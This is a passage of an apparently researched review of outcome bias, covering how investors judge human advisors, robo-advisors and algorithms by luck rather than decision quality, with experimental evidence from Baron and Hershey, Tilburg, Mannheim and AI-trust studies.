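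Newer data also suggest that past success is a poor guide. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues followed US funds up to December 2025. They work for S&P Dow Jones Indices, whose business is the indices that active funds try to beat. Of the funds investing in large companies that were in the top half in 2021, only 4.5 percent stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with 6.25 percent if every year were a coin toss. But of the top half in 2023, 49 percent stayed there in both 2024 and 2025, about twice the 25 percent expected by chance. This could be due to skill, or the same kinds of shares may have done well three years running.

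Ganti and colleagues also compared two consecutive five-year periods. Of all US share funds in the top half in 2016–2020, 30 percent were in the top half again in 2021–2025. Of those in the bottom half in the first period, 29 percent reached the top half in the second, so having won before made almost no difference. Ganti and colleagues compare the 30 percent with the 50 percent expected by chance, which is too harsh because over a third of the earlier winners had closed, merged or changed their style.

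The results behind this average differ widely by type of fund. Among small-company funds, 15 percent of the earlier winners reached the top half, compared with 49 percent of the earlier losers, so picking past winners would have lowered an investor's chance of holding a top-half fund. Among high-yield bond funds, 56 percent of winners reached the top half, compared with 28 percent of losers. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Europe Persistence Scorecard* reports a repeat rate of 16 percent for global share funds over the same two periods.

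Clients should also consider how likely an advisor is to be good before they see any returns. According to Morningstar's *US Active Passive Barometer* (2026), only 21 percent of active strategies survived and beat their passive counterparts over the ten years through 2025. Some of those were lucky, so the share of good ones could be lower. A client who starts with an estimate of 21 percent instead of 50 should raise it to 25 percent after the gain in the first calculation and lower it to 16 percent after the loss.

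Differences in skill may be even smaller among robo-advisors than among these mutual funds, because many robo-advisors buy index funds instead of trying to pick winning shares. But mutual funds are regulated and diversified, so somebody who finds an unknown trading app online has more reason than a mutual fund investor to fear an advisor that loses 5 percent a year.

### What a proof or a certificate adds

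The client can use the likelihood ratio for quality information too. Here it measures how much more often a good advisor would have the proof or certificate than a poor one, which depends on what "good" means.

A proof can settle whether an advisor always gives cautious clients low-risk portfolios, as long as the proof covers the current software and defines "cautious" and "low-risk" sensibly. An advisor that breaks this rule for even one set of client answers can't have a valid proof, so the likelihood ratio is infinite.

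The same proof shows very little about whether an advisor is good if "good" means earning 6 percent a year instead of 4. In the second half of the example from Tausch and colleagues, clients who seek risk may receive a riskier portfolio, but the example doesn't require the extra risk to raise their returns. Tausch and colleagues also mention robustness, a property engineers often try to prove, which means that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. A perfectly robust advisor could still recommend overpriced funds to every client.

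A proof might still be indirect evidence of earning skill if careful firms were more likely both to pay for one and to invest well. Tausch and colleagues note that proofs take a lot of computing and time, and they draw on the idea that people do well to trust signals that are hard to produce. If 30 percent of good earners and 20 percent of poor ones had a proof, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and seeing a proof would raise belief that an advisor is a good earner from 50 to 60 percent, more than five years of 10 percent gains would. But nobody knows whether proofs and earning skill are linked in this way. Proofs help separate good firms from bad ones only if bad firms find them harder to produce, and a bad investment rule may be just as easy to verify as a good one.

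A certificate is informative only if poor advisors seldom get one. If 90 percent of good advisors and 80 percent of poor ones are certified, a certificate raises the probability that an advisor is good from 50 to 53 percent. If only 10 percent of poor ones are certified, it raises the probability to 90 percent. Failing can be more informative than passing. In the first case, failing would lower the probability from 50 to 33 percent.

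Whether quality information is more informative than investment success, as Tausch and colleagues claim, therefore depends on what the client wants to know. The claim is right that the proof is better evidence than returns of whether the portfolio suits the client. A loss of 3 percent a year could come from a suitable or an unsuitable portfolio. Only an extreme result would help. If a cautious client lost 30 percent in one year, for example, it would be fair to conclude that the portfolio was never low-risk. The claim is unproven for the advisor's skill at earning returns. The return is weak evidence of that skill, but the proof may be no evidence at all, and the value of the certificate depends on how many poor advisors would have failed certification.

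Most clients presumably want both a suitable portfolio and a decent return after costs. For judging the likely return, the fee may be the most useful information about an advisor's quality. Fama and French found that active funds as a group roughly matched their benchmarks before expenses and trailed them by 0.8 to 1 percentage point a year after expenses. A client can see a one-point difference in fees on a price list, but would need many decades of returns to detect it there.

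Clients may take "proven" to mean "profitable", and online shoppers have made a similar mistake. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of a seal that covered shops' business and security practices but raised consumers' expectations of the products.

### When is judging by results justified?

Researchers disagree about when it is a mistake to judge a decision by its outcome. Baron and Hershey accept outcomes as evidence when the judge lacks information the decision-maker had. They consider outcomes most useful when the decision-maker knew much more, especially if the decision-maker also has a motive to mislead. This describes a client judging a firm with a secret model quite well.

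Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, later used this argument to criticise studies in their own field that treated any influence of outcomes as a bias without establishing that it was one. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rests on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of reasoning that if it rained, the street is wet, so a wet street means that it rained, when someone may have washed it. Applied to decisions, the reasoning would be that bad decisions often lead to bad outcomes, so a bad outcome probably means a bad decision.

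Lipshitz is right that this doesn't follow, but Bayes' rule does not require it. In the first calculation, the loss raises the probability that the advisor is poor from 50 to 59 percent. For a client who was 95 percent sure that the advisor was good, the same loss raises that probability only from 5 to 7 percent. Even after the loss, this client would be wrong to conclude that the advisor is probably poor.

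Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without deciding whether it is a bias. For this reason, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (*Looking back on the London Olympics*, 2015) often use the neutral term "outcome effects". They think it is fair to speak of bias to the degree that people give the outcome too much weight relative to other information about the decision. They surveyed 282 people in Britain and Germany shortly after the 2012 Games. The better people thought the Games had gone, the better they rated the decision seven years earlier to hold them in London (correlation of 0.46 in Britain and 0.36 in Germany). The respondents knew little of what the Olympic committee had known, so part of this effect may have been a reasonable inference from the outcome.

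"Undue weight" is also the right standard for robo-advisors, but applying it requires knowing what clients believed beforehand. Tausch and colleagues did not ask participants how common they thought poor advisors were or how badly they thought such advisors performed, so we can't say how much of the change in trust was a mistake.

### How luck leads to overtrust and undertrust

Even a client who follows Bayes' rule perfectly will sometimes trust the wrong advisor. Take 1,000 good and 1,000 poor advisors from the first calculation and let them invest for five years. Their results would be roughly as follows:

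| Five-year average | Good advisors | Poor advisors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year or more | 275 | 186 |
| Between −3% and 10% | 635 | 666 |
| −3% a year or less | 90 | 148 |

About 40 percent of the advisors with excellent results are poor ones that got lucky. Clients who take those gains as a sign of skill trust these advisors too much, and may invest more or accept more risk. About 38 percent of the advisors with bad results are good ones that got unlucky, and their clients may leave an advisor they should have kept. These errors are small for a client whose belief that the advisor is good moves only to 56 or 41 percent, but much larger for one who moves to 91 or 30 percent without good reason to expect terrible advisors.

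Later results correct these errors slowly, if at all. A client who leaves after a loss may never see how the advisor does afterwards, and so can go on trusting it too little indefinitely. Clients who stay with a poor advisor that got lucky do see new evidence, but random variation in returns can hide a two-point shortfall for decades.

Sellers can also choose which results clients see. Fama and French describe how fund companies commonly start funds with their own money and tend to open them to the public only if the returns are attractive. A firm that privately ran ten poor strategies with independent returns for five years would have an 87 percent chance that at least one of them averaged 10 percent a year or more. If it advertised only that one, the client would see a genuine record that was almost worthless as evidence of skill.

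## Experiments in which the outcome is known to be chance

Clients usually can't see how a robo-advisor reached its decision, so some of their reaction to a gain or a loss may be a reasonable inference about the quality of that decision. Experimenters can rule this out by telling participants what the decision-maker chose and knew, and how likely each result was. They then tell participants the result, which depended only on chance. Participants show outcome bias if the result changes how they rate the decision.

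### Surgery, roulette and a deck of cards

Baron and Hershey ran five experiments of this kind with American students. In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

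Across all pairs of cases that differed only in the result, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. The effect might have been larger if each student had not seen both versions of every case, since many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the result into account. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the result, and all four had rated the successes higher on average.

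Students may have suspected that a real physician would know more than the description mentioned, so the third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's outcome affected their ratings even when he took the $200. They rated that choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Investors can make the same mistake when they judge their advisor against whatever investment happened to do best that year.

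The fifth experiment came closest to the choice of an advisor. Each of 111 students imagined that another student was choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. A red card would win them $20 each and a black card nothing. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. The other student tried each deck once, and either won both times or lost both times. Baron and Hershey measured how willing participants were to let this student make the next two choices as well, before and after they learned the results:

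| | More willing | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two wins | 18 | 1 | 37 |
| After two losses | 5 | 20 | 30 |

About half the participants had a good reason to prefer the student who lost. In their version, the student started with the unknown deck and then switched. A student who won had drawn a red card, which suggests that the deck contains many red cards, and so should have stayed with it. A student who lost had drawn a black card and was right to switch. Participants still became more willing to rely on the winner.

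The first experiment had only twenty students, too few for a good estimate of the effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw only one version and had to answer questions about it correctly before rating the decision. When the physician had decided to operate, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (d = 1.10). When the patient had decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77).

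The larger of these effects is close to the gap in trust between gains and losses that Tausch and colleagues found (d = 1.25). The two measures are too different for us to subtract one effect from the other and attribute the remainder to inference. But a gap of roughly that size can clearly arise even when the result contains no information about the decision.

Only 44 people in the replication, about 6 percent, said that the outcome should probably or definitely not count, a much smaller share than in the original. They were biased too (d = 0.64), though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. Most of the others seem to have thought it right to judge a decision by its result. They were asked only after rating the decision, so they may also have been defending their rating. People who had read of a success considered outcomes slightly more important than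 people who had read of a failure, which fits the idea that they were defending their ratings.

Aiyer and colleagues had no group that rated the decision without knowing the result, so their experiment can't show whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both.

### Human agents who invest for a client

Economists in Tilburg and Heidelberg added such a comparison group when they tested outcome bias in investing. All three of their experiments used the same gamble. An agent decides how much of a client's money to put into a risky asset, which returns 250 percent with probability 1/3 and otherwise loses everything. The rest stays safe. The risky investment fails two times out of three, but its expected return is 2.5 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3, or about 17 percent.

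In the first experiment, 134 students in Tilburg played in pairs for small amounts of real money. The client had 100 points to invest and could reward the agent with up to 100 more from a separate payment. About half the clients set the reward knowing only how much the agent had invested, while the others also knew the result. Each pair played five rounds, so clients had a reason to reward the kind of investment they wanted to see again, but no such reason to reward luck.

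Clients who knew the result gave the agent an average of 28.78 points after a success and 10.54 after a failure. Clients who did not yet know the result gave about 19 points whether the investment later succeeded or failed. With the amount invested held constant, a success still earned the agent 16.6 more points than a failure.

In the second experiment, 297 Americans were asked online to imagine a financial advisor investing $10,000 for them, with either $1,500 or $8,500 going into the risky asset. Before any result, the cautious investment decision scored 4.39 out of 7 for satisfaction and the bold one 2.39. Participants who knew the result rated the decision and the outcome separately, so they could easily say that they disliked the gamble but were glad it had paid off. A lucky result nevertheless strongly raised their rating of the decision at both levels of investment. A failure lowered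 it less, and for the cautious investment the fall was small enough to be chance.

These clients may have had no clear idea of what they wanted until they saw the result. In the third experiment, 162 clients in Heidelberg therefore first said what share of risky investment they associated with each of five strategies, from "very conservative" to "aggressive growth", and then chose one. After that, another participant invested up to €10 for them, and they replied with one of four messages, from very dissatisfied to very satisfied.

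Clients whose agent had ignored their request and got lucky were more satisfied with the decision (an average of 1.1, where positive numbers mean satisfaction) than clients whose agent had followed it and been unlucky (0.6). Whether the agent had followed the request made a significant difference only after a failure. The labels were vague and clients had to work out whether the agent had complied, so some may have given a disobedient agent the benefit of the doubt. They did so more readily when they had made money.

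This result may help explain why a proof that FinBot respected clients' preferences had so little effect on trust. In Heidelberg, clients could see whether the agent had invested the amount they asked for, but their satisfaction still depended more on luck than on whether the agent had followed their request.

Clients who reward luck can also encourage bad decisions. In the Tilburg experiment, each extra point an agent had invested added 0.46 points to the reward after a success, but the reward after a failure did not depend significantly on how much the agent had lost. An agent who wanted large rewards therefore had reason to take more risk, whatever the client preferred.

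Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, designed an experiment around a more extreme case, in which clients may pay agents to choose an option that is plainly worse. Suppose a die decides the payoffs of two investments:

| Roll | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment A | €10 | €20 | €30 | €40 | €50 | €60 |
| Investment B | €19 | €29 | €39 | €49 | €59 | €9 |

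A is the better choice before the roll. Its best payoff is higher than B's best, its second-best is higher than B's second-best, and so on down to the worst. But B pays more on five rolls out of six. If clients see both results and give a bonus when their agent's choice paid more, an agent who wants the bonus will choose B. Loewenfeld predicts that outcome bias can lead clients to mistakenly create this incentive.

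### When the agent can delegate to an algorithm

All these agents were human. Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain’t blaming you*, used the same gamble but let the agent either invest personally or delegate the choice to an algorithm. They found outcome bias in both cases.

Ismagilova (2023), in *Human technology interaction*, a doctoral thesis, gives the details. The 901 participants came from the UK, and 400 of them acted as clients in the main experiment. Half of these clients judged their agent before the result and half after it. They could add up to 50 points to the agent's pay or take up to 50 away. Their average rewards were remarkably similar to those in Tilburg:

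| | Result still unknown | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilburg (0 to 100 points) | 18.9 | 28.8 | 10.5 |
| UK (−50 to +50 points) | 20.6 | 32.4 | 11.4 |

When the agent had delegated to the algorithm, success raised the reward by 12.1 points and failure lowered it by 10.3. When the agent had invested personally, the figures were 11.5 and 8.2. The differences between the two cases are far from significant, but the standard errors are large enough that the effect of a failure could differ by about 8 points in one direction or 13 in the other, which is about as much as the effect itself. The experiment shows that outcome bias persists when an algorithm makes the choice, but it can't show that the bias is equally strong.

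Only the human agent gained or lost points, and nobody rated the algorithm's own decision. A client who took away points after a failure might have been blaming the agent for trusting the algorithm. The algorithm was also very simple, picking at random from investments that people had made in an earlier session. A robo-advisor's client has no human agent in between, so we can't assume that they would judge the software the same way.

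About half of the agents delegated to the algorithm, whether or not the client would know the result before setting the reward. Among those who kept control, the amount of risk taken did not differ significantly between the two cases. So the agents didn't exploit the clients' bias, perhaps because the possible rewards were small.

### Choosing whom to copy

On some trading platforms, investors can choose another user and automatically copy that person's trades. Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026), in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, tested how people make this choice. In their main experiment, 589 participants in the UK made a series of choices between gambles for real money. For some of these choices, they could pay a fee to use the decision of one of five earlier participants instead.

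The researchers had rated the earlier participants' decisions by how much money each participant had needlessly given up, for example by choosing a gamble that was worse than another on offer. Three of the five participants had high ratings and two had low ones, but the two with low ratings had earned the most. Earnings depended heavily on which rounds the computer had picked for payment and how the gambles had turned out.

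- When participants saw earnings but no quality ratings, over 90 percent of those who delegated chose one of the two high earners.
- When they saw quality ratings but no earnings, over 90 percent chose someone with a high rating.
- When they saw both, about half chose a high earner with a low rating.

The first group had little else to go on and could reasonably have hoped that high earnings were a sign of skill. The third group had no such reason to rely on earnings, which add almost nothing once the quality rating is known. Yet showing the earnings raised the share who chose one of the two high earners from under 10 percent to about half. This increase is clearer evidence than the final share alone, since 40 percent would have chosen a high earner at random. Participants who had answered every comprehension question correctly on the first attempt chose in much the same way, so confusion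 is an unlikely explanation.

The quality rating also had a large effect, cutting the share of high earners from over 90 percent to about half. Every candidate had this simple label, so participants could tell good from bad at a glance. In the robo-advisor experiment, by contrast, participants read about one certificate or one proof and had nothing to compare it with.

Copying high earners can also lead people to take more risk. Freer and colleagues describe an experiment by Apesteguia and colleagues (2020) in which the top earners had mostly taken big risks and been lucky. Participants who could copy them took considerably more risk.

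### Why people judge by luck

Baron and Hershey suggest that people learn a useful rule, that bad results are a sign of bad decisions, and then apply it where it doesn't work. The rule works well for judging a plumber or a restaurant, whose work we rarely see. People who have used it for years may keep using it even when an experimenter has told them everything relevant.

Disappointment is another possible cause, since clients who have just lost money may take it out on the agent. Clients who have won may also think it fair to share their winnings. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, designed an experiment that can separate these explanations. Agents could pay to improve a client's chance of winning a prize, but whether the client won still depended on chance. The client saw exactly how much the agent had paid and could then pay to punish the agent.

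With effort held constant, clients punished agents for bad luck as severely as for a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. Outsiders with no stake in the result punished bad luck just as severely, so their own disappointment can't have been the reason. A wish to even out incomes can't have been the reason either, because the outsiders earned less than half as much as the agents and had to spend their own money to punish them.

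The investment experiments also suggest that fairness is not the only cause. The online experiment involved no real money to share, and in Heidelberg the messages cost nothing. In Tilburg, the size of a loss made no significant difference to how much clients gave, whereas clients who were simply more generous when richer would have given less after a large loss than after a small one. Fairness may still have affected how much the winners gave.

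Brownback and Kuhn then showed another group of outsiders an agent's effort and luck in one round and asked them to guess the agent's average effort over all rounds. Bad luck lowered the guesses as much as a drop of 0.25 standard deviations in observed effort would. The outsiders thus treated luck as a sign of character even though they were paid for accurate guesses. This supports the idea of a misapplied habit of inference, but the effect is much smaller than the 1.4 standard deviations for punishment, so mistaken beliefs about character probably explain only part of the bias.

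Some people openly believe that luck is a personal quality. One student in Baron and Hershey's fourth experiment wrote that a good result shows a physician has "good luck with his decisions". After the researchers excluded students who thought results should count, the others still rated physicians slightly more competent after a success, by 3.4 points on a 100-point scale.

Knowing the result may also draw people's attention to the arguments that fit it. After a death in surgery, the 8 percent risk looks like a more important reason not to operate. Baron and Hershey found signs of this when physicians made the decision, but not when patients did, and conclude that this shift in attention can't fully explain the effect. Aiyer and colleagues found that people who had read of a success were more likely to think that most others would have made the same choice. That belief accounted for about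 15 percent of the effect in an unplanned analysis.

Participants may not have believed what the experimenters told them, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Someone who suspects that the physician overlooked a warning sign is making an inference, though without good reason. Such suspicion is less plausible with a roulette wheel, yet the bias appeared there too. Brownback (2025), in *Outcome bias*, has registered a further experiment on whether it matters how researchers present the role of chance.

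### Why gains weighed more here and losses in the robo-advisor study

In the online investment experiment, success raised ratings more than failure lowered them, but in the robo-advisor experiment, the loss seems to have had the larger effect. The two results may be compatible, because the gains and losses were very different in size.

The risky asset had an expected return of about 17 percent, so a success was 233 percentage points better than expected and a failure was 117 points worse. Failure was also more common, so clients had less reason to be surprised by it. In the robo-advisor experiment, the loss was probably further from participants' expectations than the gain was. People in both experiments may therefore have reacted more to the result that was further from what they expected.

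Relative to their size, losses may even have had more effect than gains in both experiments. In the Tilburg experiment, success raised rewards by 9.9 points and failure lowered them by 8.3, although the success was twice as far from the expected return as the failure. Per percentage point of that distance, failure had about 1.7 times the effect of success. The same calculation for the dependability ratings in the robo-advisor experiment also gives about 1.7 if participants expected a return of 5 percent a year, but only 1.2 if they expected 6 percent.

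The evidence that gains weighed more is also fairly weak. The difference between the two effects was not significant in Tilburg, and in the UK experiment (11.8 points up, 9.2 down) it was well within the range of chance. The limits of the scales could have contributed to the difference in some cases. Tilburg clients could not give less than nothing, and the bold investment in the online experiment started so low on the scale that its rating had little room to fall. But the cautious investment had plenty of room in both directions and showed the same pattern.

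Some of the difference may come from what participants knew and whether researchers asked them about reward or trust. A robo-advisor's loss can be evidence against it, and Tausch and colleagues had told participants that the strategy was unsuccessful. In the chance experiments, participants learned nothing new about the agent from a failure. People give a reward for a past outcome, and many feel that success deserves one, much as gamblers tip the dealer after a good hand. Trust concerns the advisor's future decisions, which could cause another loss.

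### What reduces the bias

The simplest remedy for outcome bias is to judge the decision before anyone knows the result. This worked in the Tilburg experiment, where rewards were set in advance and so could not depend on luck. Brownback and Kuhn also found that clients who could not see the result responded twice as strongly to the agent's actual effort as those who could.

Few people choose to judge without seeing the result. When Brownback and Kuhn let clients decide whether to see the result before punishing, nearly 90 percent looked if it was free, and 30 percent were willing to pay to look. When the agents controlled the information, they were nearly twice as likely to reveal good luck as bad. An investment firm does much the same when it advertises after a good year.

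Clients of a robo-advisor can hardly avoid seeing their returns. Writing down an opinion of the advisor beforehand probably isn't enough to prevent outcome bias, since everyone in the robo-advisor experiment rated their trust before seeing the result and many evidently changed their minds. Clients might do better to decide in advance which results would justify leaving, but none of these experiments tested that.

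Judging a lucky bad decision alongside an unlucky good one can increase outcome bias rather than reduce it. *Overcoming the outcome bias* (Sezer, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports five experiments in which participants judged a person with fair intentions whose action turned out badly, a selfish person whose action turned out well, or both together. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants who judged both together gave the outcomes more weight, because outcomes are easier to compare than intentions. Drawing participants' attention to the intentions before they judged the two people helped.

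Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, later faced allegations of data fraud over other papers. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who collected the data for their joint work, her three co-authors state that she was not involved in collecting any data for this paper.

If the finding holds for investments, a table that ranks advisors by past returns would make outcome bias worse. Judging by the experiment on copying, adding a column for decision quality would help, but about half the investors in that experiment still chose someone with high earnings and low decision quality.

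The third remedy is to remove doubt about whether the decision was right. Participants in the investment experiments knew what the agent had done, but not whether it was the best choice, since that depends on how much risk a person wants to take. Some may have used the result to judge whether it was. *Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?* (Bachmann, 2018) reports an experiment in which participants made investment decisions with or without an advisor who removed this uncertainty. Chance then produced a gain, a loss or a neutral result. The advice could eliminate outcome bias in how participants judged the quality of the decision, especially after a loss.

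When Bachmann controlled for how good people thought the decision was, those with an advisor reacted more emotionally to bad results than those without one, and they were less willing to decide the same way again after a loss. Similarly, clients who understood a proof or certificate might accept that the advisor had made a good decision and still want to leave after a loss.

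## Experiments in which users watch an algorithm's results over time

Most of the experiments so far showed people a single result. Real clients keep receiving new ones, so they can learn more. Suppose a user thinks a prediction program is right either 80 percent or 60 percent of the time, and considers the two equally likely. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the rate is 80 percent by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, or 1/2. After ten answers, eight of them right, the odds are (4/3)⁸ × (1/2)², or about 2.5, which is a probability of 71 percent. After forty answers, 32 of them right, the probability is over 97 percent.

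A user who doesn't know how a program works can still learn how good it is by following its results, provided that they keep watching and the program's quality stays the same. For investments this would take decades, because returns are so noisy. Experimenters can shorten the process by showing people dozens of decisions in under an hour.

### Ten choices between a manager and an algorithm

Economists in Mannheim let students choose repeatedly between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm. They ran twelve sessions with 114 participants in all. In each session, the participant with the best score on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy became the manager, and the others were investors.

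The manager and the algorithm each chose between a bond and a stock six times in a row. The bond always paid €3. The stock paid either €5 or €1, with a 70 percent chance of €5 in its good state and a 30 percent chance in its bad state. The computer picked the state at random before each block of six decisions and did not reveal it, so the only clue was what the stock paid.

The algorithm used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of the good state and then chose the investment with the higher expected payoff. The good state was more likely if the stock had paid €5 more often than €1, so in that case the algorithm chose the stock. It chose the bond if €1 payoffs had been more frequent, and it chose at random if the counts were equal, as they were before the first payoff. Investors knew that the algorithm was designed to maximize expected return but not how it worked.

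Before each of ten blocks, investors chose whether the manager or the algorithm would determine their earnings. They then watched every decision and payoff of both, and after each block saw how much each had earned in total. One randomly drawn block counted for real money.

The algorithm earned slightly more than the managers, by €0.58 per block on earnings of about €19. When both cost the same, the share of investors who chose the algorithm fell from 56 percent at the start to 44 percent by the fourth and fifth blocks, then rose to 63 percent in the last two.

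As the students saw more results, their earlier opinions had less influence on their choices. In a survey some weeks before the experiment, they had rated investment algorithms on a five-point scale. Over the whole experiment, a rating one point higher was associated with a 24-percentage-point higher chance of choosing the algorithm, but by the last block the difference was only about 6 percentage points.

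The investors handled known fees much better than uncertain differences in skill. When asked what they would do if one advisor cost at least €1 more per block, over 80 percent chose the cheaper one. This was sensible, since the algorithm's average advantage was worth less than €1.

### Separating luck from skill

The Mannheim researchers could calculate how much of each payoff was luck. Suppose the stock has paid €5 three times in a row. This happens with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 in the good state and 0.3³ = 0.027 in the bad state. The two states were equally likely at first, so the probability of the good state is now 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027), or 92.7 percent.

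The stock's expected payoff is €3.80 in the good state (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1) and €2.20 in the bad state. Weighted by the probability of each state, the overall expected payoff is 0.927 × 3.80 + 0.073 × 2.20, or €3.68. An advisor who now buys the stock makes a decision worth €3.68. That decision is equally good whether the stock pays €5, which includes €1.32 of good luck, or €1, which reflects €2.68 of bad luck.

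An advisor who buys the bond at this point gives up €0.68 in expected payoff. But the stock still has a 33 percent chance of paying only €1, in which case the bond earns €2 more despite being the worse choice. At its average advantage per block, the algorithm would need more than three blocks to make up that €2.

When one advisor earned more than the other in a block, luck was the main reason 65 percent of the time. Investors' next choices responded strongly to luck in the previous block, but the researchers detected no response to skill. The researchers got a similar result when they counted mistakes. Investors reacted to choices that turned out to pay less, and after controlling for this, the researchers found no clear effect of whether the choice had matched the stock's true state.

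This is a purer case of outcome bias than the reaction to the robo-advisor's loss, because investors could see every decision and had the information to judge it. But to judge the decisions they had to keep count of the stock's payoffs, and nobody told them that this count was enough. In the experiment on copying other investors, where each candidate had a simple quality rating, about half the participants chose by quality even when they could see earnings.

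The finding is limited because differences in skill were much smaller than differences in luck, which makes a response to skill harder to detect. Investors may have noticed skill slightly. It is also unclear how many of them should have switched, since in about half of the blocks the manager made decisions as good as the algorithm's throughout, and an investor with such a manager lost little by staying.

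### Do people forgive algorithms less than humans?

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than a human. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) popularized the term with experiments on forecasting tasks, such as predicting how well business students would do. Participants who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even though it had been more accurate than the human forecaster. If people treat robo-advisors this way, a loss should reduce trust in them more than it would reduce trust in a human advisor.

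The Mannheim researchers found no clear sign of this. Investors reacted 20 to 60 percent more strongly when the algorithm fell behind the manager than when it got ahead, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Even if real, they would be partly reasonable, because the algorithm fell behind less often and usually by less. Among investors who switched, the algorithm's errors mattered slightly less than the manager's.

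One possible reason for the difference is that the Mannheim investors could not invest for themselves. In many other experiments, participants choose between the algorithm and their own judgment, and those who reject the algorithm may simply be overconfident. The Mannheim investors also knew the possible payoffs and their probabilities, so they had less reason to expect that an algorithm would never lose.

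Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026) review other evidence from finance in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* and conclude that it is mixed. In one experiment they cite, investors were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a human. In another, whether people adopted the algorithm depended mainly on how well they had done on their own.

### Seeing outcomes compared with reading explanations

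Many researchers have hoped that people would trust AI more if it explained its predictions. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, compared explaining predictions with showing people the actual outcomes. They ran the experiment twice, with 800 and 711 participants, and presented it in 2024 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, as *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*.

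Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then went through the couples again with an AI system's predictions and could revise their estimates. Some got no explanation, some saw a chart of the factors that most influenced the system's predictions in general, and others saw a chart of the factors that most influenced its prediction for that couple. Half of each group also learned the actual outcome after each couple.

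The researchers measured reliance by the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI prediction)

Someone who first says 40 percent, sees the AI predict 80 and settles on 60 has moved halfway to the prediction, which gives a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who adopts its prediction. The measure becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the prediction, so the researchers left out cases where the two were less than 15 points apart. They had planned a limit of 5 points, but the results were similar with either limit.

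Seeing outcomes raised the weight of advice by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. The four estimates for the explanations were increases of 0.09 to 0.15, and only one was statistically significant. Outcomes thus had about twice the effect of explanations, a much smaller difference than that between investment results and quality information in the robo-advisor experiment.

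The AI was more accurate than the participants on average, so everyone could gain by listening to it. The table gives the average reduction in error after participants saw its predictions:

| | Outcomes not shown | Outcomes shown |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 14.6% | 18.5% |
| General explanation | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| Explanation for each couple | 15.8% | 21.4% |

Showing outcomes added 4 to 6 percentage points. This gain was significant in the first experiment but not in the second.

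The gain was modest partly because participants did not become better at telling good predictions from bad ones. Without explanations, the AI made 21 percent of estimates worse when participants saw no outcomes and 23 percent when they did. But seeing outcomes made the changes larger in both directions. When an estimate improved, the error fell by 43 percent instead of 31, and when it got worse, the error rose by 72 percent instead of 62. Participants who saw outcomes apparently learned that the AI was good and followed it more closely, even when it was wrong.

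Single cases also changed how much participants relied on the AI. In an unplanned analysis, Ahn and colleagues found that when participants saw outcomes, their reliance usually grew from one couple to the next, but it fell after the AI had led them away from a better estimate of their own. A client might well rely less on an AI advisor after it talks them out of an investment that then doubles in value.

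### When the advisor competes with the client

Investors can compare an advisor's return with their own. Maier, Menold and McComb (2022), in *The Relationship Between Performance and Trust in AI in E-Finance*, gave 45 people $5 to invest in a 30-turn simulation. On each turn, participants divided their money between four imaginary stocks and an AI that invested in the same stocks. The researchers measured trust by the share participants gave the AI, although this is closer to a measure of reliance.

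Participants changed this share only about every third turn. When they did, the gap between the AI's return and their own explained 13.6 percent of the variation in how much they changed it. The AI's return alone explained 5.4 percent and their own return 2.3 percent. A lead of ten percentage points for the AI was associated with an increase of about 11.5 points in its share. Over all turns, including those without a change, the gap explained less than 4 percent.

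It makes sense to judge the AI by the gap, because the participant's own return serves as a rough benchmark.

But the experiment probably exaggerates how closely people followed the gap. The researchers programmed the AI so that its chance of doing worse than the participant equalled the share of money it received, so someone who gave it 75 percent faced a 75 percent chance that it would do worse. High shares therefore tended to come before bad results, and a high share also has more room to fall than to rise. A participant who picked shares at random would produce some of the same correlation.

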